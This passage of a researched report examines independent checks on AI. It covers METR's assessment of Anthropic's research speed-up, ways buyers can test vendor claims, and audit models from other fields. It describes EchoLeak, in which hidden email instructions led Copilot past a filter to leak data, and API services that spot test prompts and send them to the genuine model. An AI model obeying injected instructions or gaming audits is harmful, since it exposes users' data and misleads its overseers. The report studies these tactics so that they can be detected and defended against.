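The same calculation gives 1.4 and about 2.4 at the ends of METR's interval, so a doubling due to AI alone is also possible. That doubling would require an overall pace of 2.25.

Anthropic's August statement instead compared the current pace with how fast the work would be moving today without AI. On the same assumptions, the other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.18, and 1.9 divided by 1.18 is about 1.6. The same evidence therefore gives 1.9, 1.7 or 1.6, depending on how someone reads the threshold. All three are below 2, but the uncertainty in the data is much larger than the differences between them. A better threshold would specify the exact comparison and how certain the company must be before it acts.

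| Source | Statement about the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report, August | Faster by less than a factor of 2 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September, as thezvi reports it | At least 1.5 times |
| METR's run of Anthropic's private numbers | 1.97 times |
| METR's benchmark estimate, November | 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR's overall judgement, November | About twice, but possibly 1.3 or 3 times |
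| Toby Ord's reading of the benchmark scores | About 1.4 times |

The September system card, a document that Anthropic publishes with a new model, doesn't contradict METR, because "at least 1.5" includes 1.9. It also includes 2, so this lower bound doesn't settle the important question of whether the company has reached an upper one.

Ord, a philosopher, argues that Mythos came from an unusually large training run, which probably produced a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump brings the estimate down to 1.4. Rodriguez thinks this is a fair point about the scores. She also cites Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who replied that the scores are only the part of METR's case that Anthropic did not redact. He may be right, but readers can't check the redacted parts.

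METR listed other reasons why its estimate could be wrong. The gains may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent figure look bigger. The acceleration also looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic with its rivals instead of with its own past, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects grew.

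Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in its latest filing for its share sale, that it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company said it was evaluating the implications.

A company selling shares has a reason to advertise rapid progress, so the admission isn't entirely against its interest. The admission also matters because Anthropic had planned to have tighter security and closer monitoring in place by now. Rodriguez wants Anthropic to keep to that plan, which she thinks requires security strong enough to stop the best-resourced hackers. An outsider could check whether those precautions are in place, which is much easier than measuring how fast research is moving.

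### The argument over the redacted evidence

Because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's full report of about 100 pages, METR says the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, by contrast, METR could state that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the text.

The redactions matter more because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, likely to stop further progress within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Another team with the same files might have reached a different conclusion, and the redactions prevent readers from checking.

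Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions by saying the details would help other companies go faster. In the statement, carried by ETV Bharat, he called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing.

His argument is weakest when applied to the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the speed-up. The estimate is one of the most important figures in the study, because progress that depends on AI could keep accelerating as the AI improves. METR says some of the redactions can't be explained without revealing the methods, and the same may be true of some of this reasoning.

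Anthropic could let a second outside team read the full report under the same duty of confidentiality. That would test whether another team reaches the same conclusions as METR without revealing anything to a competitor, although more people would know the company's secrets. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the report, which would show the evidence to people Anthropic did not choose.

Outsiders can already check part of the benchmark evidence using public data. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried this expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but Rodriguez reports that the exercise convinced Tadepalli the result was right. He could not check the 80 per cent figure this way.

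## Checking claims about an AI product or security tool on sale

A business choosing an AI product can usually get a trial account, and it can hire an assessor to attack the product and measure the results. It can't read the vendor's logs or question its engineers, both of which METR did at Anthropic, but this testing is enough to check many sales claims if they are specific.

### What "blocks 99% of attacks" leaves out

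Suppose a vendor claims its security tool blocks 99 per cent of prompt injection attacks. The buyer first needs to know which attacks the vendor tried. Perhaps it tried 1,000, of which 950 were old and widely known and 50 were new. If the tool blocked all the old attacks and 40 of the new ones, it blocked 99 per cent overall but only 80 per cent of the new ones. Attackers will use whatever still works, so the 80 per cent figure is a better guide to how well the tool will protect the buyer.

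Testing more attacks also gives a more precise block rate. If the tool blocked 99 attacks out of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of attacks it lets through runs from about 0.2 to 5.5 per cent. If it blocked 9,900 out of 10,000, the interval narrows to between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. An attacker who can keep trying will do better than a single-attempt figure suggests.

The vendor should also say what it counted as a block, because a tool may raise an alert while the agent still sends the data. The vendor may have tested an older version, or used a strict setting that it turns off by default because customers complain. The buyer also needs to know how much harmless work the tool stopped. If it wrongly holds back 2 per cent of messages, an office that receives 500 a day will lose or delay ten of them.

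The most useful test compares results on the same tasks with the tool on and off. If 95 of 100 attacks fail against the agent alone, and 99 fail with the tool on, the tool has stopped four of the five attacks that would have worked. That may be worth paying for, but it is much less than "blocks 99%" implies.

An assessor needs permission to test a live service by attacking it, because this can break the service's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers and auditors who test in good faith and follow established practices.

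### Two protections that fell short

In June 2025, the security research group Aim Labs published details of a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. According to Ezell and colleagues, an email containing malicious instructions could make Copilot reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge. The user didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft had a filter to catch such instructions, but Aim Labs got past it.

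Aim Labs had reported the flaw privately earlier that year. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers before publication, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said it knew of no customers the flaw had harmed.

One successful attack disproves a claim that a filter stops every hidden instruction, but it doesn't show how often the filter fails. After the vendor repairs the filter, an outsider can check the repair only by repeating the attack and trying variations on it, because the vendor may have blocked the exact example it received without fixing the underlying weakness.

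Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use AI to look for weapons at the entrances to schools, hospitals and stadiums. IPVM, a publication that tests security equipment, obtained an unpublished report on the scanner through a public records request. In 2022, news coverage of the report revealed that the scanner had missed large knives in 42 per cent of 24 walk-throughs. The public version had left out this result.

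With only 24 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, running from about 24 to 61 per cent. But even 24 per cent is far too high for a scanner whose maker says it finds weapons reliably. A small test can therefore disprove a sweeping claim, though showing that a product works would take a much larger one.

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. According to the complaint, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. When the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50 per cent. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred it from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

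IPVM made evidence public two years before the FTC acted. Schools that bought scanners in the meantime could have asked for the full test report, which is a sensible request whenever a vendor quotes an outside test.

### Whether a service runs the model it names

Many businesses use AI models through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests and receive text. The API's operator could save money by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The customer would then learn little from any safety test of the advertised model.

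Asking a model for its name doesn't reliably show which model it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave three models a hidden instruction to call themselves LLaMA, and they usually did. Even without such an instruction, models asked for details such as their size answered correctly less than 5 per cent of the time.

A better test compares the service with a reference copy of the model. Suppose an assessor puts the same question to the reference copy 200 times and gets answer A in 70 per cent of them. The service gives answer A in 55 per cent of 200 attempts. The standard error measures how much the gap between two such samples typically varies by chance:

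√(0.70 × 0.30/200 + 0.55 × 0.45/200) ≈ 0.048

The gap of 0.15 is about 3.1 standard errors. If both ran the same model with the same settings, a gap that large would appear in only about one in 500 tests. This is strong evidence of a difference if the assessor chose the question in advance. But an assessor who tried 100 questions and reported only the widest gap would have almost a one in five chance of finding one this large even if the model and settings were the same.

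*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) extended this idea to whole passages of text. The test sends each of 20 to 25 prompts about ten times to both the service and the reference copy, then compares the answers position by position. If the models are the same, an answer from the service should match a reference answer about as often as two reference answers match each other. In simulations, the test typically detected an altered model 77.4 per cent of the time.

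Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services based on Meta's Llama models, offered by nine companies in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company. The results are now too old to guide a purchase, but the published code lets others repeat the work.

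More recent evidence comes from "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers. It tested eight models at each of three services with a fingerprinting tool, which compares a model's answers to set questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed. At two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

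Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on three honest and three dishonest services that they set up themselves. It wrongly flagged honest services 3 per cent of the time, which would explain fewer than one of the 11 failures. However, it matched one service's GPT-5-mini to the larger and more expensive GPT-5. That match may be a mistake, because a dishonest service would have little reason to substitute a more expensive model.

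A service can also pass the identity test and still be a bad purchase. All three services appeared to run the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they answered only about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's thinking time to save money. Customers therefore need to test the work they care about as well as the model's identity. The price bore no clear relation to how much accuracy the customer lost.

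### Innocent reasons for a difference

A gap of 3.1 standard errors shows that the service behaves differently from the reference copy, but not why. The operator may have added a hidden instruction to answer cautiously, which could easily reduce answer A from 70 to 55 per cent of responses. It may have changed the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are, or applied a penalty that reduces repetition. Some operators add a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets them recognise their service's text later.

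Operators also compress models by storing their internal numbers less precisely, which makes them cheaper to run. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the operator promised. Compression can be hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained software to tell compressed models from the originals by the text they produced, and it did no better than guessing.

Some differences are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. Nobody detected the faults for weeks, and at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

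An assessor who finds a gap should therefore ask the operator for its settings and rerun the reference copy with them. If the gap disappears, the settings explain it. But operators often don't document their settings, so TokenRhythm Technologies designed a test that allows for many possible settings (*API-TAIL*, 2026). The assessor runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely that copy would be to produce each of the service's answers. Legitimate settings tend to shift the likelihood of all the answers together, and the test corrects for most of that shift. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely and compares the total with what legitimate settings can produce.

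This approach can detect a service that swaps models for only some requests. TokenRhythm simulated services that sent 10 per cent of requests to another model. With 200 requests, the test caught the swap at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. On 26 real services that appeared to be honest, its false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. But it almost always missed one close substitute, the previous release of the same model at the same size, when the answers were long and came from the developer's own platform. TokenRhythm also reports that Gao and colleagues' method caught none of the 10 per cent swaps. An independent comparison would be useful, because TokenRhythm used its own adaptation of that method and a poor result for it makes TokenRhythm's test look better.

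The assessor can build a reference copy only if the model is open-weight. For a closed model such as GPT-5, the only reference is the developer's own API. Comparing a reseller's service with that API can reveal that the reseller is serving a different model, but it can't show whether the developer itself is serving what it advertises. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outsiders typically see only the ordinary user interface and can't control the settings or access the logs. It tries to identify models from the reasoning summaries that some services display.

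### Signed records from protected hardware

An operator that is willing to cooperate can provide stronger evidence through attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs a record of what it ran. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describe the main parts of the process. For a safety test, it would work roughly like this:

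1. The operator loads the model and the test code into a protected area of a processor, which even the machine's owner can't read or change.
2. The hardware calculates a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the model or the test.
3. The auditor sends a random number, which prevents the operator from reusing an old record.
4. The test runs. The hardware signs a record of the hash, the random number and the result with a key that the auditor can trace back to the chip maker.
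5. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the one for the approved model and test code.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes this approach for AI safety tests, so that auditors and users can verify a result without the developer revealing its model. To help a customer, the live service would also have to produce a signed record with the same model hash as the test, because otherwise the operator could test one model and sell a different one.

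*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which applies attestation to services that pass requests on to AI models, points out that a valid signature proves which code ran but not that the code is harmless. Someone still has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program with the attested hash. Signing a score on an easy test also doesn't make it better evidence that the product is safe.

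*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) deals with proving that an agent's protections are running. A signed proof of this kind would stop a vendor from quietly turning off a filter to save money. It would not have prevented EchoLeak, because Aim Labs got past a filter that was already running.

The buyer must also trust the hardware. In 2024, researchers showed that tampered memory modules could defeat the protected area on some AMD processors, in an attack called BadRAM. AMD issued a fix. An auditor therefore needs to check that the machine has the latest security updates as well as a valid signature.

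### When a finding expires

Even an accurate finding can go out of date without the customer noticing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, though Ezell and colleagues note that the individual changes had looked beneficial to the company. A customer who had tested GPT-4o a week earlier would have had an accurate report that no longer described the model's behavior.

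In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests the service has changed. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 services. They asked some of the operators to explain. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details.

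That is an average of 0.86 changes per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a finding would have about a 65 per cent chance of still applying to the same system six months later. At Fireworks, where changes were most frequent, the chance would be one in three. Some of the changes may have been harmless hardware or software updates, so a detected change is a reason to test again, not proof that the product has become less safe.

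A version name doesn't guarantee that the model behind it stays the same either. A 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had begun sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Customers who missed the notice could have kept using the old name without knowing that the model had changed.

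Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to carry validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for it to hold. If one of them changes, the finding should lapse automatically. They recommend occasional in-depth reviews of slow-moving matters such as management, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated checks on whatever changes fastest. A customer could apply the same idea to a test of an AI assistant:

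| Validity condition | How the customer might notice a change | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor runs the same model | A notice from the vendor, or different answers to a fixed set of prompts | The model's identity, then the main attacks |
| The hidden instructions and filters are the same | More refusals, or a change in style | Attacks and harmless tasks |
| The assistant has the same tools and permissions | The customer's own settings | Attacks that use the new access |
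| No important new attack has appeared | Published research such as EchoLeak | The new attack and variations on it |

The last condition can fail even if the vendor changes nothing. A product that resisted every known attack in January may be vulnerable in June because attackers have found new ones. Customers therefore need a date for the next test even if they trust the vendor to announce its updates.

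The more often a customer runs a test, the more false alarms it produces. A weekly test with a false alarm rate of 6.9 per cent, the highest that TokenRhythm measured, would wrongly flag an honest vendor three or four times a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reduces this problem by combining evidence over time with a statistical method designed for repeated checks. A customer can also repeat a failed test with new prompts before complaining to the vendor.

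Dishonest operators may learn to recognise the checks. Cai and colleagues describe a service that detects well-known test questions and sends them to the genuine model, while ordinary customers get a cheaper one. A fixed set of prompts makes results easy to compare over time but is easier to recognise, so an assessor can keep it private, mix it with ordinary requests and add new prompts each time.

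## How independent assurance works in finance, pollution control, aviation, payment cards and antivirus testing

Outsiders check listed companies, factories, airlines, shops and antivirus vendors. Each field has had to decide who chooses the outsider, who pays, what the outsider has a right to see, who publishes the result, who oversees the outsider and what happens after a bad result. In pollution control, researchers have run an experiment that shows how much some of these decisions matter.

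### Finance: an auditor that the client pays

US law requires listed companies to have an outside firm audit their accounts, and each company pays its own auditor. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen stopped auditing listed companies the following year.

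Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling certain services to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial software. The company still pays the auditor, but a committee of its board does the hiring, so the executives who prepare the accounts no longer choose who checks them. A similar ban in AI would probably make Accenture choose between promoting Anthropic's products and testing its safeguards, and Goodfire choose between correcting OpenAI's models and judging them.

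The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects the auditors. Every year it inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients, and it inspects those with fewer at least every three years. It must also publish a report on each inspection, which no other US regulator with inspection powers has to do, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

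Inspectors pick a sample of each firm's audits and look for cases where the auditor didn't gather enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2025, the PCAOB (2026) found such deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed. It cautions that such a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong.

The combined deficiency rate of the four largest audit firms fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025, according to Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had a rate of 5 per cent, PwC 9 per cent and KPMG 13 per cent. Other auditors did much worse. The next two firms, Grant Thornton and BDO, had rates of 33 and 34 per cent. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in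 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025.

The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the audit profession's view, treats the falling rates as a sign of real progress. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 per cent to 5 per cent in two years, and the PCAOB hasn't published a study of the latest improvement, though it published one the year before. Audit firms can privately ask the board to change a draft report. The four reports are dated over a span of nine weeks, which might mean that some firms did so, though the post acknowledges that this is speculation.

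The author also calculates that luck alone would produce Ernst & Young's latest improvement about once in 6,000 times, but the calculation assumes that the inspected audits were chosen at random. The PCAOB warns in its *U.S. Triennial Firms Inspection Data*, which covers smaller firms, that the audits it inspects aren't representative and that results may not be comparable from year to year. Inspectors could have found fewer problems just because they picked easier audits.

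Outsiders can't settle the question because the drafts and the firms' objections are confidential. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be more credible if it published how it selects audits and how many findings it drops after a firm objects. It would also need some protection from political pressure, since a government that can replace the whole board can weaken the checks on every auditor at once.

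### The Gujarat experiment

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat went to court because factories were dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court then required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. On paper, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors that filed false reports.

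By 2009, the regulator, the plants and the auditors all thought the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was the 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They placed 233 plants in the new system at random and left 240 in the old one. The experiment covered two years of audits, and the new system had four parts:

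- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

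Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants in the old system. They found about 56 per cent of the readings within the legal limits, while the plants' auditors had reported about 85 per cent within them. For airborne particles, the auditors reported readings just under the limit, where they would attract little attention, at 73 per cent of the plants. The repeated readings were just under the limit at only 19 per cent of the plants and above it at 59 per cent.

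The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of readings to about 5 per cent. Auditors in the new system still reported too many readings just under the limit, so some dishonesty remained. Several audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

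Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

This result is less certain than the fall in false reports. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.4 standard deviations, and giving the most extreme readings less weight lowers the estimate to 0.11. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The regulator's past decisions help explain why. It used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where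 a plant was only slightly over. Most plants had little to fear from an honest report, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries, and that the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

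### Which parts of the reform mattered

Every plant in the new system received the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can keep a higher fee without doing better work. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone repeats the readings. And an auditor assigned at random will still skimp on the work if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an audit.

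The evidence for some of the individual parts is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, auditors in the new system reported a jump in pollution of about 0.26 standard deviations. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

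Evidence from finance also suggests that it matters who pays the assessor. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The study was observational, so other differences between the companies may explain part of the gap.

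Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. But the regulator hadn't introduced repeat on-site checks by 2019, according to 3ie, which funded the original study. The state is therefore running a weaker system than the one the researchers tested, and nobody has shown that it works as well. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the reform but kept their old rules.

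India introduced national rules for environmental audits in August 2025. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis by two law students, says the rules assign auditors at random. But a government official's report overrides the auditor's if the two differ, and nobody has to publish the audit. An official under pressure from a powerful company could therefore set aside an honest audit without the public seeing it.

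### What AI could copy from Gujarat

Developers could adopt random assignment and pooled payment even though researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the risks of AI. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this would be between $10 million and $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to move to a different developer after a set period.

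The fund would give an assessor less reason to please a particular client. But the developers would still supply most of the money, and they could collectively reduce it if they disliked the results. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, should help start the fund. Contributions required by law would be harder to withdraw than voluntary ones.

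Random assignment works best when there are many qualified assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas only a few organisations can currently assess whether a developer might lose control of its agents. Even a random draw among three assessors would stop a developer from always choosing the most lenient. A developer might reasonably reject an assessor with poor security or close ties to a rival, so the rules would have to specify who judges such objections. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where they need time to learn a client's business, which would suit AI companies too.

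Repeated measurements and accuracy bonuses are harder to copy because they depend on a standard test. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, so a large gap between their reading and the auditor's usually meant the auditor's was wrong. Some AI tests could be repeated in a similar way. A second team could rerun a fixed set of prompt injection attacks, check whether a safety filter runs on every service, or take a new sample from a company's logs. The developer would need to keep an unchanged copy of the model for the second team.

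A second team could review a broad judgement, such as METR's conclusion that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, by studying the same evidence. But if the two teams disagreed, no measurement would show which was right. An accuracy bonus would then reward agreement with the other team, so assessors might try to guess what it would say.

AI assessors also do too few audits for occasional random checks to have much effect. Suppose that a dishonest auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings, and that each had a separate 20 per cent chance of a repeat. The chance that someone would repeat at least one of them is:

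1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If an AI assessor did only two dishonest audits a year, an overseer checking at the same 20 per cent rate would have only a 36 per cent chance of selecting at least one of them. The overseer would need to repeat part of almost every AI audit to create a similar risk of discovery.

### Aviation: investigators with legal powers

US law puts the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, in charge of investigating civil aviation accidents. It doesn't need permission from the airline or manufacturer to investigate a crash, and it can take custody of the wreckage, inspect records and require people to testify. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, so it can also criticise the regulator's decisions.

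The NTSB still needs the manufacturer's expertise, so it invites companies whose products or staff were involved to join the investigation as "parties". A party supplies engineers to help collect and interpret the facts and can submit its own view of the cause, but it can't send lawyers or insurers. The NTSB's staff then write the analysis without the parties, and its board decides the probable cause.

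The arrangement gives manufacturers some influence over the investigation of their own products. In 2000, researchers at RAND warned about these conflicts of interest and recommended that the NTSB make more use of independent experts. The NTSB can discipline a party that breaks the rules. In June 2024, it found that Boeing had given reporters non-public information about the investigation into a panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. It cut off Boeing's access to the information investigators had gathered, but could still subpoena Boeing's records.

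Legal powers can't recover evidence that no longer exists. In the same case, investigators struggled to find out who had removed and refitted the panel at Boeing's factory, because Boeing had no record of the work and had recorded over its security footage. Someone investigating an AI incident with a subpoena would have the same problem if the developer had deleted its agents' transcripts.

The NTSB investigates the causes of accidents and leaves it to the courts to assign blame. Lawyers can't use its reports on probable cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use the factual material its investigators gather. This gives companies and employees less reason to fear helping the investigators. NASA runs a separate scheme that lets pilots and other aviation workers report their own mistakes in confidence. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if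 the person reports it to the scheme within ten days.

The main benefit of giving an AI investigator similar powers would be that it could set the scope of its own investigations. OpenAI set the scope of the Hugging Face investigation. An agency like the NTSB could have set the scope itself and still used OpenAI's engineers, who knew the systems best. But the NTSB can't order an airline or manufacturer to fix anything. It makes recommendations, and the FAA decides whether to turn them into rules.

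### Payment cards: approved investigators after a breach

When criminals steal card details from a shop or hotel, card networks such as Visa and Mastercard can require the business to hire a forensic investigator. The business pays for the work and picks the investigator from a list kept by the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, which the major card networks founded in 2006. It can't hire a firm that has recently assessed or helped run its security, because that firm might be investigating its own mistakes.

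The investigator sends its report to the business, the card networks and the bank that handles the business's card payments, so the business can't hide a bad report from them. The public doesn't normally see it. A business at fault may have to pay for fraud losses and replacement cards, and in the worst case could lose the ability to take cards. Few shops or hotels could survive that, so they usually cooperate.

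An approved investigator can still reach the wrong conclusion. In 2015, the casino operator Affinity Gaming sued the security company Trustwave, which had investigated a theft of card data and reported that the breach was contained. Affinity said a second firm later found that the attackers were still active. Trustwave disputed the claims. The council reviews investigators' work and can remove firms from its list, but that doesn't help a client who has already relied on a bad report.

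A breached company can also run a separate inquiry for its lawyers. After the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target, one team from Verizon investigated for the card networks while another advised Target's lawyers. A court later allowed Target to keep most of the second team's work confidential. AI developers could do the same. For example, OpenAI could keep CrowdStrike's advice to its lawyers private, as long as another investigator had a duty to report to the companies that OpenAI's agents had harmed.

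AI has no equivalent of the card networks, which can demand an investigation because businesses depend on them for payments. Cloud providers, large customers and insurers could play a similar role if their contracts required an approved investigation. But some of the largest cloud providers also build AI models or own shares in companies that do, so they might not want to push hard for investigations.

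### Antivirus: testers that vendors can refuse

An antivirus laboratory usually exposes each product to the same malicious files and websites and counts how many it blocks and how often it raises a false alarm. Vendors often pay to take part, which gives the laboratory a reason to please them.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and testers, adopted a shared standard in 2018. Testers can still choose their own attacks and scoring, but they must publish a test plan, notify vendors in advance and let them comment on how the tester has set up their products. AMTSO then checks whether the tester followed the rules.

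NSS Labs, an American company that sold its test results to corporate buyers, objected to the standard. CrowdStrike had already gone to court in 2017 to stop NSS from publishing a test of its product, but the court refused. In 2018, NSS sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and AMTSO, accusing them of agreeing to boycott testers that didn't follow the standard. AMTSO and the vendors denied it.

NSS settled its dispute with CrowdStrike in 2019 and withdrew the 2017 results, saying that it hadn't set up the product properly. It also dropped its case over the standard that year and closed in 2020. A vendor with the right to check the settings could have caught the mistake before publication. But if vendors will only work with testers that follow rules the vendors helped to write, they can shut out a tester whose methods they dislike.

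Some vendors have also tried to make their products look better than they are. In 2015, three testing organisations found that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had submitted products with a rival's detection software switched on, although most customers had a version with it off by default. The testers withdrew Qihoo's awards from that year. AI testers can reduce this risk by buying the product as an ordinary customer would.

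Vendors can also withdraw from tests. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs well-known tests in which security products face a simulated attack modelled on real hacking groups. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted to use their resources elsewhere. Only 11 vendors took part, compared with 19 in 2024. The explanation may be true, since the tests take up engineers' time, but buyers lost a useful source of evidence for comparing those three companies with their rivals.

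### The six answers side by side

| Field | Who chooses the outsider | Who pays | What access is guaranteed | Who publishes | Who checks the checker | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company audits | A committee of the company's board | The company | Accounts, records and staff | The company publishes the auditor's opinion | The PCAOB, under the SEC | Corrected accounts, and possible penalties for the company and auditor |
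| Pollution audits in Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | The plant, at a fixed fee | Site visits and pollution measurements | The report goes to the regulator | The regulator reviews reports, without on-site repeats as of 2019 | A warning, fine, closure or loss of electricity |
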